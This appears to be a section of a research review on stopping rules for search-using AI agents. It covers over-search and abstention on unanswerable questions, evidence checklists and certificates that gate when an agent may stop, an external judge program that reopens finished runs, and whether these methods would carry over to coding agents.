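The over-search study by Xie and colleagues shows a drawback of search that SAAS doesn't address. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but it lowered their abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. The paper's headline figures, a gain of 24.0 percent and a loss of 12.8 percent, are relative changes.

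This could be because models learned from rewards to keep searching, but Xie and colleagues didn't train any models, so they couldn't test that explanation. They found another likely cause in the search results. Models abstained on 89 to 99 percent of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved evidence suggested that there was no answer, but on only 16 to 20 percent when all of it seemed to support an answer. Writers seldom state that something is unknown, and only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for these questions contained any sign that there was no answer.

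Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Asking models to assess whether a question was answerable before they answered it raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2 to 61.5 percent across six models, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. Giving the models examples of good abstentions instead raised abstention to 63.4 percent, but they still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require further training.

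SAAS trains agents in this way, but its reward gives them no reason to abstain. If a question has no answer, all eight attempts fail and searches are not penalized. To encourage abstention, the reward would also have to count a justified "I don't know" as correct.

### Evidence for every part of the answer

A trained judge can still accept a collection that lacks a needed fact. Two methods from August 2026 make this error less likely by requiring evidence for each part of an answer before the agent may stop.

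*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) first lists the facts that an answer requires. If the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, the list would contain the director's name and birth date. After each search, a trained model compares every new sentence with every item on the list and labels each pair a match, a partial match or neither. The agent may stop only when every item has a match, so finding the director's name alone is not enough.

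The list came either from the benchmark's record of supporting facts or from a small model that was given only the question. Real agents would have only the model's list. Roh and Han also tried asking an untrained model whether the evidence was sufficient. The table shows how many search rounds each method saved with an agent that used Qwen2.5-3B and usually searched until its budget ran out.

| Rounds saved | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
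|---|---|---|---|
| HALT, benchmark's list | 37% | 45% | 20% |
| HALT, model's list | 17% | 18% | 2% |
| Asking an untrained model | 13% | 28% | 10% |

With the model's list, the share of correct answers changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Asking the untrained model saved more rounds on two of the three benchmarks, but on HotpotQA it often stopped the agent too early, and HALT's answers scored 1.9 F1 points higher. The weak part of HALT was the model's lists, which overlapped with the benchmark's lists on HotpotQA with an F1 of only 0.455. But bad lists mostly prevented HALT from stopping the agent. When none of the listed subjects matched a needed page, HALT never ended the search.

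The same check can keep an agent searching. A larger agent, using Qwen2.5-7B, nearly always stopped by itself, and on 51 to 79 percent of questions it did so before HALT had found a match for every item on the benchmark's list. When Roh and Han forced it to continue on the 511 HotpotQA questions where this happened, the share of correct answers rose from 16.2 to 32.3 percent. The gain was 26.2 points where the extra searching completed the list and 2.7 points where it did not. Across all HotpotQA questions, the gain was 8.2 points with the benchmark's list and 7.1 with the model's. A separate model wrote the scored answers from the collected text, so the gain shows that the text had improved but not that the agent would have used it.

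HALT was much less effective when the agent had to search all of Wikipedia. In the main tests, each question came with a small set of paragraphs that included the evidence. In the Wikipedia test, even with the benchmark's lists, HALT let the 3B agent stop early on 6.4 percent of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6 percent, and saved only 4 percent of the rounds. When HALT approved a stop, 39.1 percent of answers were correct, compared with 10.9 percent overall, so its approval could help a system decide when to abstain.

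HALT's checks also use computing power, processing roughly 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than they saved. HALT was still faster because a model reads text more quickly than it writes. In a timed test, the average question took 40.6 seconds with HALT using the model's list and 47.4 seconds without HALT.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) leaves the final check to ordinary software. The agent must submit a certificate that lists each part of its answer, the tool results that support it, and any calculation it made. Suppose a user asks for a shop's average daily sales in March. The software checks that the cited results exist, that the tool calls succeeded, and that the data are for the right shop and month. It then recalculates the average. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue.

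Liu tested this on synthetic data tasks. Each task started once with all the necessary evidence and once with some of it missing. The comparison methods were a controller reproduced from existing agent software and a language model that read the full record of the run.

| Method | Stopped without support, something missing | Refused to stop, nothing missing | Finished with support, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
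| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model as judge | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Certificate | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The zero in the first column largely follows from the design, since the software rejects any answer that lacks the required support. A method that never let agents stop would also score zero there, so the last column is more informative. The certificate prevented unsupported stops without reducing the number of finished tasks. It used about 0.9 more decision turns and 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

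Liu acknowledges that many of the test faults match the checks, which favors the certificate. The method also needs a trusted list of everything the answer must contain. The agent can't lower the standard by changing this list, but any requirement missing from it goes unchecked. The software can confirm only values it can look up or recalculate.

HALT's lists are easier to produce, because a model writes them from the question, but they are less reliable. Both methods replace the general question of whether the context is enough with a check against a list, but someone or something still has to work out what belongs on that list.

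### Reopening a run after the agent has stopped

A check inside the agent's own loop may never run if the agent decides to finish first. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) put the check in a separate program that starts the agent and monitors it. When the agent reaches a decision point, the program waits until the result files are complete and sends a summary to a judge, which is a separate call to a language model. If the work doesn't meet the agreed requirements, the program can send new instructions, even after the agent has written its final report. An instruction in the original prompt can't do this because nothing makes the agent act on it after the run has ended.

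The agent's task was to improve the part of a vegetation model that predicts wildfires. In one run, the agent appeared to have finished, but the program made it try combinations it had not yet tested. These brought no improvement, so the agent kept the original model, now with better grounds for doing so. In another run, the agent tried to stop with a result so close to the starting point that the difference could have been noise, and the program required more work.

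These are individual cases, and Srinivasan and Paragiri didn't measure how often the program reopened a run for no benefit. The judge and the agent both used GPT-5.5, so they may miss some of the same problems. The clearest result is that the program made the agent continue after it had decided to stop. *CAVEAT*'s verification tool, by contrast, ran only if the shopping agent called it.

### New domains and code

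None of these studies tested its method on code, and most stayed close to the material they started with.

| Method | Developed on | Most distant test |
|---|---|---|
| CaRT | Medical interviews; mathematics separately | Skin diseases; competition mathematics |
| S2G-RAG | Factual questions | Other factual questions |
| SAAS | Two sets of factual questions | Five other sets |
| HALT | HotpotQA | Two other sets; search over all of Wikipedia |
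| Certificate | Synthetic data tasks | Three kinds of fault added later |
| Search Discipline | Wildfire model | None |

SAAS reduced searches on all five unfamiliar question sets, and HALT's sentence checker was as accurate on 2WikiMultiHopQA as on HotpotQA, which it was trained on. Both results show some transfer between sets of factual questions. Nobody tested whether the medical version of CaRT could judge a mathematical argument, or the reverse.

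Applying CaRT's recipe to code would take a lot of computation. Labeling an interview with 20 answers requires 1,000 attempted diagnoses, and the equivalent for a coding agent would be 1,000 patches, each with its own test run. Jumps of 50 points might also be rare, since models often fail to fix a bug even when they have everything they need. Feng and colleagues collected cases from coding-agent runs, with expert-checked lists of the code still required, and these could provide pairs with less computation.

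*SWE-Explore* found that a model can rarely fix an issue without seeing the relevant code, so SAAS would count almost every repair task as requiring search. Its reward could then discourage extra searches, but there would be almost no tasks where it could teach the model to skip search entirely. A patch that passed weak tests by luck could also set N_min too low.

The checklists have a more basic problem, because a bug report rarely reveals everything the fix will depend on. HALT writes its list before the first search, so it would have missed the constructor in the Requests case. Roh and Han do suggest updating the list as evidence comes in. S2G-RAG writes a new list after every search, so a version for code could add the constructor once the agent had decided to use its class. Developers could train that version using the gold contexts in *ContextBench* instead of the list of needed Wikipedia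 pages.
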